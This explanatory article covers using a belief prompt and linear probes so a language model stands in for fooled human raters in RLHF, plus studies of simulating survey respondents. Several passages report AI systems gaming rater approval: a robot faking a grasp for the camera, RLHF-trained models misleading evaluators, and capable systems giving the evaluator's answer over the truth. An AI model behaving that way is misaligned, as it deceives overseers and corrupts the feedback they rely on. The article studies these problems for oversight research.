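# Prompting a language model to judge like a typical human evaluator, and whether its internal states follow

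## Why a model would be asked to judge like a human rater

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Because people wrote most of that text, a model can also predict, more or less well, how a person would answer a question or mark a piece of work. A rating, choice or answer that a model gives in place of a person is called a simulated judgement. Prompting a model for one can be as simple as adding an instruction to judge the input as an ordinary person would.

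A model that judges like a human rater could be a cheap substitute for surveys and paid raters. It could also be useful in AI safety. People sometimes misjudge the AI behaviour they are rating, and AI systems still learn from those ratings. If a model could reproduce the misjudgement as well as the rating, researchers might be able to correct for it. To do that, they would need to find the rater's mistaken belief in the model's internal workings, so human-like answers alone would not be enough.

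### Learning from ratings

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how AI systems learned such goals from people who compared short clips of behaviour. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the procedure as a cycle. The AI starts by acting at random. Periodically, a human evaluator, or rater, watches two clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The researchers fit a second program, the reward model, to score behaviour in a way that explains the rater's choices. The AI then practises by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get high scores from the reward model, while the rater compares new pairs of clips, chosen where the system is least certain which is better. With about 900 bits of feedback,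 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip in about 70 hours of simulated practice. Giving that feedback took the rater less than an hour.

Developers have since made the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. It is affordable because the reward model stands in for the human rater. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct program, from the approval of an individual rater with limited time, and both of these from the reward model's imitation of that approval. Training directly raises only the reward model's score. If raters tend to approve long or assertive answers, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, and the language model will learn to produce them.

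Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made people approve wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found what they consider major bugs in the training code, and when they corrected them for one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their own empirical evidence as partial. The distinction between the three quantities does not depend on whether the original figures are right.

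### A false belief in the ratings

The standard example of a rater's mistake comes from the 2017 work. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that on video it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

That repair works once somebody has noticed what the raters are getting wrong. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) use the same incident, with a ball as the object, to argue for a more general repair. The raters' values are fine. They like grasping, believe that the robot grasped the ball, and reward it accordingly. The harm comes when the training procedure attributes their approval to what the robot really did.

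Suppose a rater values the feature "the ball was grasped" at 1 and everything else at 0, where a feature is a property of the AI's behaviour that a person may care about. In the misleading clip, the hand is in front of the ball but doesn't grasp it, so the behaviour is worth 0 by the rater's own standard. But the rater's feature belief, meaning how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, is 1, so the rater gives the clip a 1. A reward model trained on this rating and the real behaviour learns that a hand in front of a ball is worth 1. If the rating is instead paired with the behaviour the rater believed in, the reward model correctly learns that grasping is worth 1, so even a mistaken rating gives good evidence about what the rater wants.

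But someone has to know what the rater believed. Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, let alone a record of how strongly each rater believed in each one for every clip. Lang and Forré therefore suggest taking the beliefs from a large pretrained model, possibly with a belief prompt, which is text placed before the input to make the model process the input as a human evaluator would.

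### How raters go wrong now

More recent studies find that people also misjudge language models with no visual illusion involved. They give this research a stronger basis than the 2017 camera-angle trick alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to check a model's answers in fields they did not know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions and could question a GPT-3.5 model at length. They were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by copying it. In the second study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions with GPT-4's answers, which were also right 75% of the time, and were told that the answers were mostly but not always correct. They had about 20 minutes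 per question to research online, and afterwards they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even where it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Their design does not fully rule out another explanation, that laymen searching the web about surgery or evidence law find misleading material whatever they believed beforehand. Only ten people did the research without seeing the model's answer, and their average accuracy was about the same. Participants also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were not uniformly credulous. For training, though, the direction of the error matters more than its cause. In the terms used above, the feature "the answer is correct" is absent, but the rater becomes more convinced that it is present as they put in more effort.

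What people hear about a model beforehand also affects how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 participants one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks: describing a picture so that an image generator could copy it, writing a job application message, and inventing funny acronyms. An introductory page described the model truthfully, as a better one, or as a worse one. Before using the model, participants who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the work depended on the model's true capability, and the description had no significant effect on it. Participants' sense that the model had met their expectations predicted how their impressions changed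 (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two rating scales), while the quality of the work did not significantly predict the change (−0.01 and 0.11).

The contrast is probably somewhat overdrawn. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with those of human judges at only about 0.3, which is also how well the judges agreed with one another. A measure that noisy would hide a modest link between quality and impressions. "Met my expectations" and "I now think better of it" are also two opinions from the same person about the same session, so they would probably correlate anyway. The study also measured general impressions of a model, which are quite different from the comparisons of single outputs used to train a reward model. It is still fairly secure that an introductory page changed people's ratings while the quality of the work stayed about the same.

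Errors of this kind are worse for training than careless ones. Careless errors vary in direction and partly cancel out across many raters, but raters who watch from the same camera angle or have read the same launch announcement tend to make the same mistakes.

Another kind of error would remain even if we knew exactly what a rater believed about two responses, because the rater may have had no settled preference between them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then, on 200 occasions, secretly showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some justified the choice they had not made.

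### Looking inside a model

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) offers a simple example of the tools needed to test whether a model holds a rater's belief somewhere. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, has 4,096 of them at each layer for every word or piece of a word. Emneby and colleagues recorded the activations at the eighth layer for the last piece of a person's name. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some property, which in this case was the person's year of birth. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Emneby and colleagues took a person born in the 1920s, shifted the activations along the probe's direction to the value found for someone born in the 1980s, and checked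 whether the model now completed "was born in 19" with a later decade.

Fine-tuning changes what a model does through further training that alters its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. For example, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to imitate a collection of answers and arguments before they applied RLHF. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a given person, character or type of person, such as "a retired nurse who distrusts computers", without changing its weights.

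Suppose a model receives the clip of the robot hand, with the instruction to judge it as a rater would, and answers, as the rater did, that the robot grasped the ball. The claim that the model's internal states also match can mean three things.

- The rater's judgement is readable: a probe on the activations can predict that the rater believes in the grasp. The model may encode just as clearly that the hand is empty.
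- The model's own representation has shifted: whatever in the activations normally marks a statement as true, or an outcome as good, now marks the grasp that way.
- The shifted representation causes the answer: shift it back by steering, and the model answers that the robot missed the ball.

A model could give the rater's answer without any shift in its internal states, by applying a rule such as "people who see a hand over a ball say that it was grasped". Its internal states could also shift without affecting the answer.

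A successful probe shows only that the rater's belief can be read from the model's internal states, and even showing that takes care. Suppose raters are right about 95 clips in 100. A probe that tracks only what really happened will match their beliefs on those 95, so the probe has to be tested on the five clips that fooled them. If it passes on those too, it has found a direction that goes with the rater's belief, but the direction that carries the model's own view of the facts may or may not have changed. To test for that change, one would fit a truth probe (a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones) on ordinary statements, keep its weights fixed, and check whether adding the instruction to judge like a rater changes its output for "the ball was grasped".

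Whether a representation causes anything is a question for intervention. Of the birth-year directions that Emneby and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest prediction error was useless for steering. Its squared error against the intended decade was 13.7, exactly what they got by leaving the activations alone, while a probe with a penalty on large weights predicted less accurately and brought the figure down to 7.1. The reason is in the algebra of the fit. Once the activations have been split into uncorrelated directions, each direction gets the weight

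w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the birth year and the activations along that direction, s² is their variance along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a trifling covariance, whether or not the model makes any use of it. Emneby and colleagues tested these probes on the same 8,000 prompts they had fitted them to, which flatters the unpenalised one, but the same thing happened in a toy model for which they could list every possible input.

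Truth probes have the same weakness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into thousands of component patterns. Removing patterns that a truth probe weighted heavily and that the model's output was also sensitive to flipped the model's true-or-false answers in 13 to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of patterns that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

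A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in an object-counting vision model, middle-layer activations for some parts of the image influenced the model's answer, although a probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could easily recover the count from activations for the same parts, but they had no influence on the answer.

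## The belief prompt and what it requires of the model's activations

Researchers normally apply a probe to the same kind of activations they fitted it on. Lang and Forré instead propose fitting a reward probe, a linear probe that predicts evaluators' feedback, while a prompt tells the model to judge like a human rater. They would then remove the prompt and use the same probe to score the AI's behaviour. The probe would learn the rater's values from what the rater believed, and apply them to the model's own representation of what happened. Whether this can work depends on some linear algebra, most of which is not specific to language models.

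### Beliefs, values and feedback

Let ξ stand for one complete piece of AI behaviour, such as everything a robot hand does in one attempt to grasp a ball, and let o stand for the rater's observation of it, such as the video from one camera. For a fixed list of features, the true features of the behaviour, λ(ξ), are numbers showing how far each feature is really present. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty in the previous section.) The rater's feature beliefs, ε(o), are a second list in the same order. A third list, the feature rewards R, shows how much the rater values each feature.

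Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their inner product, written with angle brackets. In Lang and Forré's model,

true return = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + λ₂(ξ)R₂ + …

feedback = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ = ε₁(o)R₁ + ε₂(o)R₂ + …

The true return is the behaviour's value by the rater's own standards. A rater who values a grasp at 1 and is 80% sure they saw one gives a rating of 0.8, whether or not the hand is actually holding the ball.

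Because the same R appears in both lines, the model makes the strong assumption that all of the rater's mistakes are in their beliefs rather than their values. For comparisons like those in Wu's experiment, where most people missed the swap, there may be no stable R. The model also doesn't correct values that an outsider would call shallow. If a rater likes confident prose for its own sake, confident prose is a feature with a positive reward, and a perfect application of the method would train the AI to write it.

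Raters in RLHF usually compare two outputs instead of scoring one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to relate these comparisons to scores. It gives the probability of preferring o₁ to o₂ as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of o₁ minus the score of o₂. Enough comparisons therefore determine all the scores up to a shared constant, and the argument below works just as well with score differences.

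*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes to deal with unreliable raters inside that formula, by adjusting the Bradley–Terry model to model annotators' knowledge and judgement. An adjustment that merely gave less weight to unreliable choices would limit the damage from a fooled rater, but it would also lose the information about values that a mistaken rating contains. Lang and Forré's model keeps that information but requires someone to supply ε(o).

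An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), represents the rater's belief as a probability for each complete behaviour that could have produced an observation. It proves that under certain conditions, RLHF with such a rater produces systems that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both. The feature model includes this rater as a special case, in which ε(o) is the average of the possible behaviours' true features, weighted by the rater's probabilities.

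Feature beliefs are more realistic for complicated work, though. Somebody who reviews ten thousand lines of code comes away with a few impressions, not a probability for every program they might be looking at. Those impressions may be inconsistent, so that no possible program fits them all. A list of feature beliefs can still record them, which a probability distribution over real programs cannot do.

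### What the ratings can settle

Suppose for now that we know λ and ε completely and only have to find R. Each rated observation gives one linear equation. If there are fewer independent equations than features, many reward lists fit the ratings equally well. This is harmless as long as they all give each behaviour the same value.

Let D be a change to the reward list that leaves all the feedback as it was, so that ⟨ε(o), D⟩ = 0 for every observation. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the true returns that such a D can make:

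ambiguity = { ⟨λ(·), D⟩ : ⟨ε(o), D⟩ = 0 for every o }

The dot stands for any behaviour, so each member of the set is a change to the whole table of returns. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the only member is "no change", which means that the feedback determines the return of every behaviour. When there are finitely many features, a belief model is complete exactly when the true features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of raters' feature beliefs about observations.

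Completeness requires raters' beliefs to vary, but not to be correct. If raters mistook every grasp for a miss and every miss for a grasp, anyone who knew about the swap could still use their ratings. But suppose that raters review code, strongly dislike security holes and never notice one. Their belief in "has a security hole" is 0 for every program, so the reward for that feature is always multiplied by 0, and the ratings would be the same if they loved security holes. Modelling their beliefs can't reveal how much they dislike security holes, because that dislike has never affected a rating. Measuring it requires including a few programs where the hole is too obvious to miss.

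### Covering

In practice nobody has the list of features, let alone the functions λ and ε. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute, and work out when it gives the right returns. Let u(ξ) and p(o) be two lists of numbers that stand in for λ(ξ) and ε(o). The two must be equally long, but they can be much longer than the human's list of features, and the individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. The substitute covers the true belief model if for every reward list R there is a list of weights w such that

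⟨u(ξ), w⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ for every behaviour ξ, and

⟨p(o), w⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ for every observation o.

The same w has to satisfy both lines.

If the substitute covers the true model and is itself complete, weights w fitted to the ratings give the right returns. Because the substitute covers the true model, at least one list of weights, w*, gives both the observed feedback and the right returns. The fitted w gives the same feedback as w*, so the difference between them has no effect on feedback and, by completeness, no effect on returns either. The fitted w therefore gives the right returns, even though it may not equal w* and the human's features are still unknown.

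A substitute covers the true model if one fixed matrix T translates both stand-ins into the human's features:

T u(ξ) = λ(ξ) and T p(o) = ε(o)

The weights w = TᵀR, where Tᵀ is T with rows and columns exchanged, then satisfy both lines of the definition, because ⟨u(ξ), TᵀR⟩ = ⟨T u(ξ), R⟩ and the same holds for p(o). The converse is also true if R can be any list. If R rewards only the first feature, the matching w is the first row of T; if R rewards only the second, w is the second row, and so on.

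The proposal needs a single translation that works for both u and p. Suppose the first number in u encodes "grasped", but in p the second number does. A separate probe could read "grasped" from each list, but a probe fitted on p would put its weight on the second number, which encodes something else in u. A successful probe on one kind of activations, the usual evidence that a model "represents" a property, therefore doesn't show that the proposal would work.

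Covering and completeness are also in tension. Adding more numbers to u and p makes a suitable T more likely to exist, but makes the ratings less likely to determine w. If the prompted activations vary in all 4,096 dimensions of a layer of Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, determining w takes at least 4,096 independent ratings. With fewer ratings, a penalty on large weights still gives a single answer, but it is the one with the smallest weights, which may not be the right one.

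### The prompt and the procedure

Lang and Forré suggest taking both stand-ins from the same pretrained model. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give a capable model the behaviour, without special instructions, and record its activations. These are u(ξ), the stand-in for the true features.
2. Run the same model with a belief prompt before the input. The wording that Lang and Forré give is "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator:". The activations are now p(o), the stand-in for the rater's beliefs.
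3. Collect ratings from human evaluators and fit a reward probe w, so that ⟨p(o), w⟩ predicts the rating.
4. Apply w to the unprompted activations without refitting it. The result, ⟨u(ξ), w⟩, is the estimate of what the behaviour is really worth, and can serve as the reward in training.

People give all the ratings, and no step uses the model's own answer to the prompt. A close match between the model's simulated judgements and real ones would therefore not by itself make the procedure work. At most, it would be a sign that the prompt has had some effect on the model.

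The first step assumes that the model can detect what really happened when the rater can't. If the deceptive camera angle also misleads the model, its unprompted activations will represent a grasp that never happened, and even a perfect reward probe will reward it.

The second step requires the prompt to replace the model's knowledge with the rater's beliefs in the same directions of activation space. This may work because a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a direction that encodes "grasped" in one run has a fair chance of encoding it in another. But Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and they are unsure about this step because the prompt might change the model's output without changing its internal representations.

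They mention other ways to get the rater's beliefs, such as fine-tuning the model to judge as people do. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, is roughly this kind of model. Fine-tuning could change the activations more thoroughly than a prompt, but it also changes the weights, so the same direction may mean different things in the original and fine-tuned models.

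Another option is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. A less capable model might be fooled by some of the things that fool people, but it won't necessarily make the same mistakes they do. For example, it may miss a ball that any child would notice but recognise a line of legal Latin that most raters couldn't read. The problem of different weights also applies here.

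When raters make mistakes because they lack information, a third option is to hide the same information from the model that stands in for them. For the robot hand, that would mean recording p(o) from the rater's single camera and u(ξ) from all the cameras. This looks like the safest option, since both recordings use the same weights and the prompted model doesn't have to role-play, but it only helps with mistakes that come from missing information. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues could consult the whole web, so there is no missing information to hide from the model.

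### A worked example

A small example, similar to ones in Lang and Forré's paper, shows how much depends on the activations. It has two features. "Grasped" has a reward of 1, and "held in front", which means that the hand is in front of the ball without holding it, has a reward of 0. The rater sees three clips.

| Observation | True features | Rater's beliefs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear grasp | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
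| Clear miss | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Deceptive view of a miss | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The two misses could be the same movement filmed from different angles. The model detects the miss even from the deceptive angle, so we can suppose its unprompted activations are just the true features.

If the belief prompt makes the activations represent the rater's beliefs, the probe's two weights must satisfy w₁ = 1 for the clear grasp, w₂ = 0 for the clear miss and w₁ = 1 for the deceptive miss. The solution is (1, 0), which matches what the rater values. The rater's mistaken approval of the deceptive miss doesn't distort the weights, because it is further evidence that the rater likes grasps. Without the prompt, the activations for the deceptive miss are (0, 1), so the probe scores it 0.

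If the prompt changes only the model's output, these activations still represent the true features. The clear miss still requires w₂ = 0, but the deceptive miss requires w₂ = 1. Least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, gives the weights (1, 0.5). Both misses then receive a reward of 0.5 because they have the same true features. An ordinary reward model fitted to the true features would give the same result, so the belief prompt doesn't help in this case.

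With more clips, w₂ becomes the share of misses that fooled the raters, for example 0.05 if they approved 5 in 100. That would make little difference to a robot that can grasp, but one that can't would get the most reward it could by holding its hand in front of the ball.

Without the clear miss, and with activations that carry the rater's beliefs, the two remaining ratings both imply that w₁ = 1 and neither constrains w₂, so the ratings are incomplete in the sense defined above. A probe with a penalty on large weights would set w₂ to 0, which happens to be right here. If the rater instead valued the hand being held in front at −1, the two ratings would be the same and 0 would be wrong.

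If the activations still reflect what is true and the clear miss is absent, the weights (1, 1) fit both ratings perfectly. The deceptive miss then gets full credit, and the mistake can't be detected from the fitting error, which is zero.

A prompt might also shift the activations part of the way. Let α be the size of the shift, so that the prompted activations for the deceptive view are (α, 1 − α): the truth at α = 0 and the rater's belief at α = 1. Least squares on the three clips then gives

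w₂ = (1 − α)² / (1 + α² + (1 − α)²)

and this is also what the deceptive miss earns.

| Size of the shift, α | Reward for the deceptive miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

Half a shift removes two thirds of the undeserved reward, but only because the data include the clear miss. Without it, the probe has to satisfy w₁ = 1 and αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 1 for any incomplete shift. Even at α = 0.99, the deceptive miss would earn full reward unless a penalty kept w₂ down.

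The word "typical" in the prompt causes a further complication because raters differ. Suppose the deceptive view fools 40% of them, so its average rating is 0.4. As long as all the raters share the same values, the average rating is the inner product of their average belief and R. If the prompted activations represent the average belief, (0.4, 0.6), the weights (1, 0) still fit all three clips exactly. But a model could reasonably assume that a "typical" evaluator believes what most evaluators believe. It would then represent the deceptive view as (0, 1), and the fit would give w₂ = 0.2. So the activations need to reflect how many raters make a mistake as well as which mistake is most common.

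### A separate direction for the rater's answer

A model computes its output from its activations, so a prompt that changes the answer must change the activations somewhere. The case in which "only the output changes" is therefore a simplification. The prompt could change the activations along a separate direction that encodes what a rater would say, without changing them along the direction that encodes what happened.

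We can see what this does to the procedure by adding a third number to the activations, equal to 1 if a rater would call the clip a grasp. With the belief prompt, the clear grasp is (1, 0, 1), the clear miss (0, 1, 0) and the deceptive view (0, 1, 1). The ratings are still 1, 0 and 1. The only weights that fit them perfectly are (0, 0, 1), so the probe relies entirely on what a rater would say.

The result of step four depends on the third number's value without the prompt. If the model then stops working out what a rater would say, the third number is always 0, and every clip earns 0, including the real grasp. If the model still works it out, the deceptive miss earns 1. This second case is plausible for a model trained on human ratings, or just on a lot of text about how people react to things. A reward of 1 for the miss is worse than the 0.5 in the simpler example, and a good fit to new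 ratings would not reveal the error. Detecting it would require scoring clips whose true worth is known, with the prompt removed.

The rater's judgement is easy to read from these activations, but the model's own representation of the grasp has not changed. If the model works out the rater's answer with or without the prompt, no single T can exist, because T would have to translate the same activations, (0, 1, 1), into the rater's belief (1, 0) with the prompt and into the truth (0, 1) without it.

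A complete shift would still leave part of the problem if the model also had the separate direction. "Grasped" and "a rater would call this a grasp" would then agree on every prompted clip, so the ratings would fit both equally well. A probe with a small penalty on large weights would give each about half the weight. If the model also computed the rater's answer without the prompt, the deceptive miss would again score about 0.5.

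*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about question answering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows even where its evaluators cannot check. In the theorem's setting, an AI system gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training questions, the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. On those questions, a sufficiently capable system will give the evaluator's answer, because that answer earns the reward.

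The theorem is about a system that chooses its answers, which a probe doesn't do, but the incentive has a close counterpart in how a probe is fitted. When the prompted activations contain both the truth and the rater's answer, the rater's answer predicts the ratings better, so least squares will favour it. Lang and Forré's procedure could avoid this problem, unlike simple training for approval, because it uses the probe on different activations from those it was fitted on. That helps only if the direction the probe relies on carries the rater's belief when the prompt is present and the truth when it is absent.

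### Whether a role can move the right direction

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test Lang and Forré's belief prompt or carry out the four steps. The closest evidence comes from studies of how a model's internal representation of truth behaves while the model plays a role.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked representations of factuality during a scripted role-play in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the representations flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The paper attributes this to role-playing, not to a deeper change in the model's knowledge.

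This is mildly encouraging for the belief prompt. Playing a role can evidently move activations along a direction that otherwise correlates with truth, and step two requires that kind of movement. But whether language models are conscious is disputed, so there is no agreed answer to measure the shift against. Producing the effect also took several turns of argument, whereas the belief prompt is a single sentence.

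The result also suggests that the unprompted activations may be unreliable. If the behaviour to be scored is a long conversation in which an AI system insists that it has done its job well, a model reading it might begin to accept that claim even without a belief prompt. In that case, u(ξ) would be a poor proxy for the truth.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that prompting models to play historical figures brought out the persona without much change in the internal representation of truth. When the researchers moved a truth probe from plain text to text in a chat format, its baseline changed but its direction did not. This result is more favourable to Lang and Forré, because a change of baseline would add the same constant to every score in step four, which wouldn't alter which behaviour scores higher.

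Neither study settles whether a model playing a role believes anything. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to hold a false belief, but it matters less for the reward probe, because the definition of covering only concerns which numbers carry which information. A model that merely plays the rater could satisfy that definition while still representing the truth elsewhere in its activations.

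Suppose that, for the three clips, the first two numbers follow the rater's beliefs under the prompt and a third records whether there was really a grasp. The prompted activations are then (1, 0, 1) for the clear grasp, (0, 1, 0) for the clear miss and (1, 0, 0) for the deceptive view. The only weights that fit the ratings are (1, 0, 0), so the probe gives no weight to the third number. Once the prompt is removed and the first two numbers follow the facts again, the probe gives the deceptive view a score of 0.

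## Simulating interviewed people and members of Congress

The belief prompt refers only to "a typical human evaluator" and leaves the model to infer who that is. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model a two-hour interview with each person it had to imitate. Their study, which Lang and Forré cite, looks only at the model's answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied models' activations while the models spoke as named American politicians.

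### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script from an existing interview project. The script asks people to tell the story of their lives and covers subjects such as whether they or their relatives have been arrested. A language model chose the follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used American survey, and filled in a 44-item personality inventory. They also played five economic games for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

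Park and colleagues simulated each participant by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt containing the person's interview transcript, telling it to imitate that person, and asking it up to four survey questions at a time. Other versions of the prompt replaced the transcript with a demographic description, a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, or the participant's answers to other survey questions, and one version included both the transcript and the survey answers. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150, and always withheld the answers they were asking the model to predict.

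The first column below gives the share of GSS questions on which the simulation chose the same answer as the person. The other two columns are calculated from the first.

| Source of the answer | Same answer as the person | As a share of the person's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
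| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

### What the 85% figure means

The study became known for the 85% score in its first version, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If a woman answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, a model that matches 68 of her original answers scores 68/80, or 85%, although it got 32 questions wrong. Dividing by her consistency is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict answers that she doesn't repeat.

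But giving everybody the most common answer, which requires no information about her, already yields a ratio of 75%. The last column of the table corrects for this by showing how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes. The interview closes half the gap, and the demographic description closes almost none of it.

The person's own consistency isn't a true upper limit either. Someone who would answer yes to a question 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes will match them 80% of the time, for a ratio of 118%. A ratio close to 100% therefore doesn't mean that a model is interchangeable with the person.

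The headline figures have changed across the study's revisions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives ratios of 83% for the interview alone and 86% for the interview and survey together, against 74% for demographics. The latest version has a new title and replaces GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the earlier analysis, with Claude Opus 5.5. Instead of a ratio, its abstract reports the plain accuracies next to the participants' own 79.5%, and it gives much more space to how simulated samples differ from real ones. Park and colleagues also added the survey-based prompts after registering their original plan, so the 72.8% result was not preregistered.

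By the researchers' count, the interview transcripts contain the answer to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted list of facts lowered it to 68.7%, so the person's way of talking contributed little. A well-informed acquaintance might predict somebody's answers in this way, and it doesn't require the model to represent the world as that person sees it.

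### Where more information did not help

On the personality inventory, the correlation between simulated and real traits rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the interview and survey together. The 0.73 is less impressive than it sounds. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park's group calculates correlations across the questions each person answered, not across people. A model can do well on that measure by knowing that most people report more agreeableness than neuroticism. The demographic prompt's average error was no lower than that of guessing the sample mean for everyone.

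Extra information did not improve the simulations of the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices missed the real ones by an average of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Guessing the sample mean gives an error of 0.28, and the participants missed their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players staying too close to the choice that earns the most money. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to simulate fallible raters, because the games are where people depart most visibly from calculation.

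Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of such "digital twins", or models of particular people. They used Twin-2K-500, a public collection of answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reported that twins built from these answers were 88% as accurate as the participants' own retests. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. 1,784 people took part, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes.

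Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748, twins given only demographics scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so most of the apparent accuracy comes from the scale and from knowing how people in general respond.

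The methods differed more clearly in their correlations. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who scored higher than others had twins who also scored higher. The average correlation was about 0.20 for full twins, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. The extra answers helped, but the twins still captured very little of how people differ.

Other survey answers raised accuracy by nine points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. The newer model may explain part of the difference. I would tentatively put more weight on the questions, though no experiment has separated the two.

 

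With Park's survey-based prompts, the model predicted a person's GSS answers from their other GSS answers, so their view on one kind of public spending could help predict their view on another. Peng's group asked about topics that the earlier questionnaires mostly hadn't covered. The economic games, the part of Park's study least like its surveys and interviews, fit this explanation.

Both groups have reason to want their results to hold up. Park and two co-authors founded a company that develops such simulations, though only after they had collected the data and done the first analyses. Peng and colleagues released all their data and code.

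A belief prompt asks for a typical rater, so getting the average wrong matters more than failing to tell people apart. In Peng's study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the paper compares to the error from surveying only about ten people. Unlike that sampling error, the twins' error would not shrink with a larger sample. Simulated people also overreact to experimental treatments. Across five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one when the simulations used demographics and 4.9 times when they used the interview and survey. If the same holds for raters, a model told that raters had read a flattering introduction to an AI system would exaggerate how much the introduction swayed them.

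### Reading a lawmaker's ideology from activations

Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so outsiders can't record its activations. Kim and colleagues used three small open models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They asked each model for a statement by a named politician and began its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations for the President and everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 people in all.

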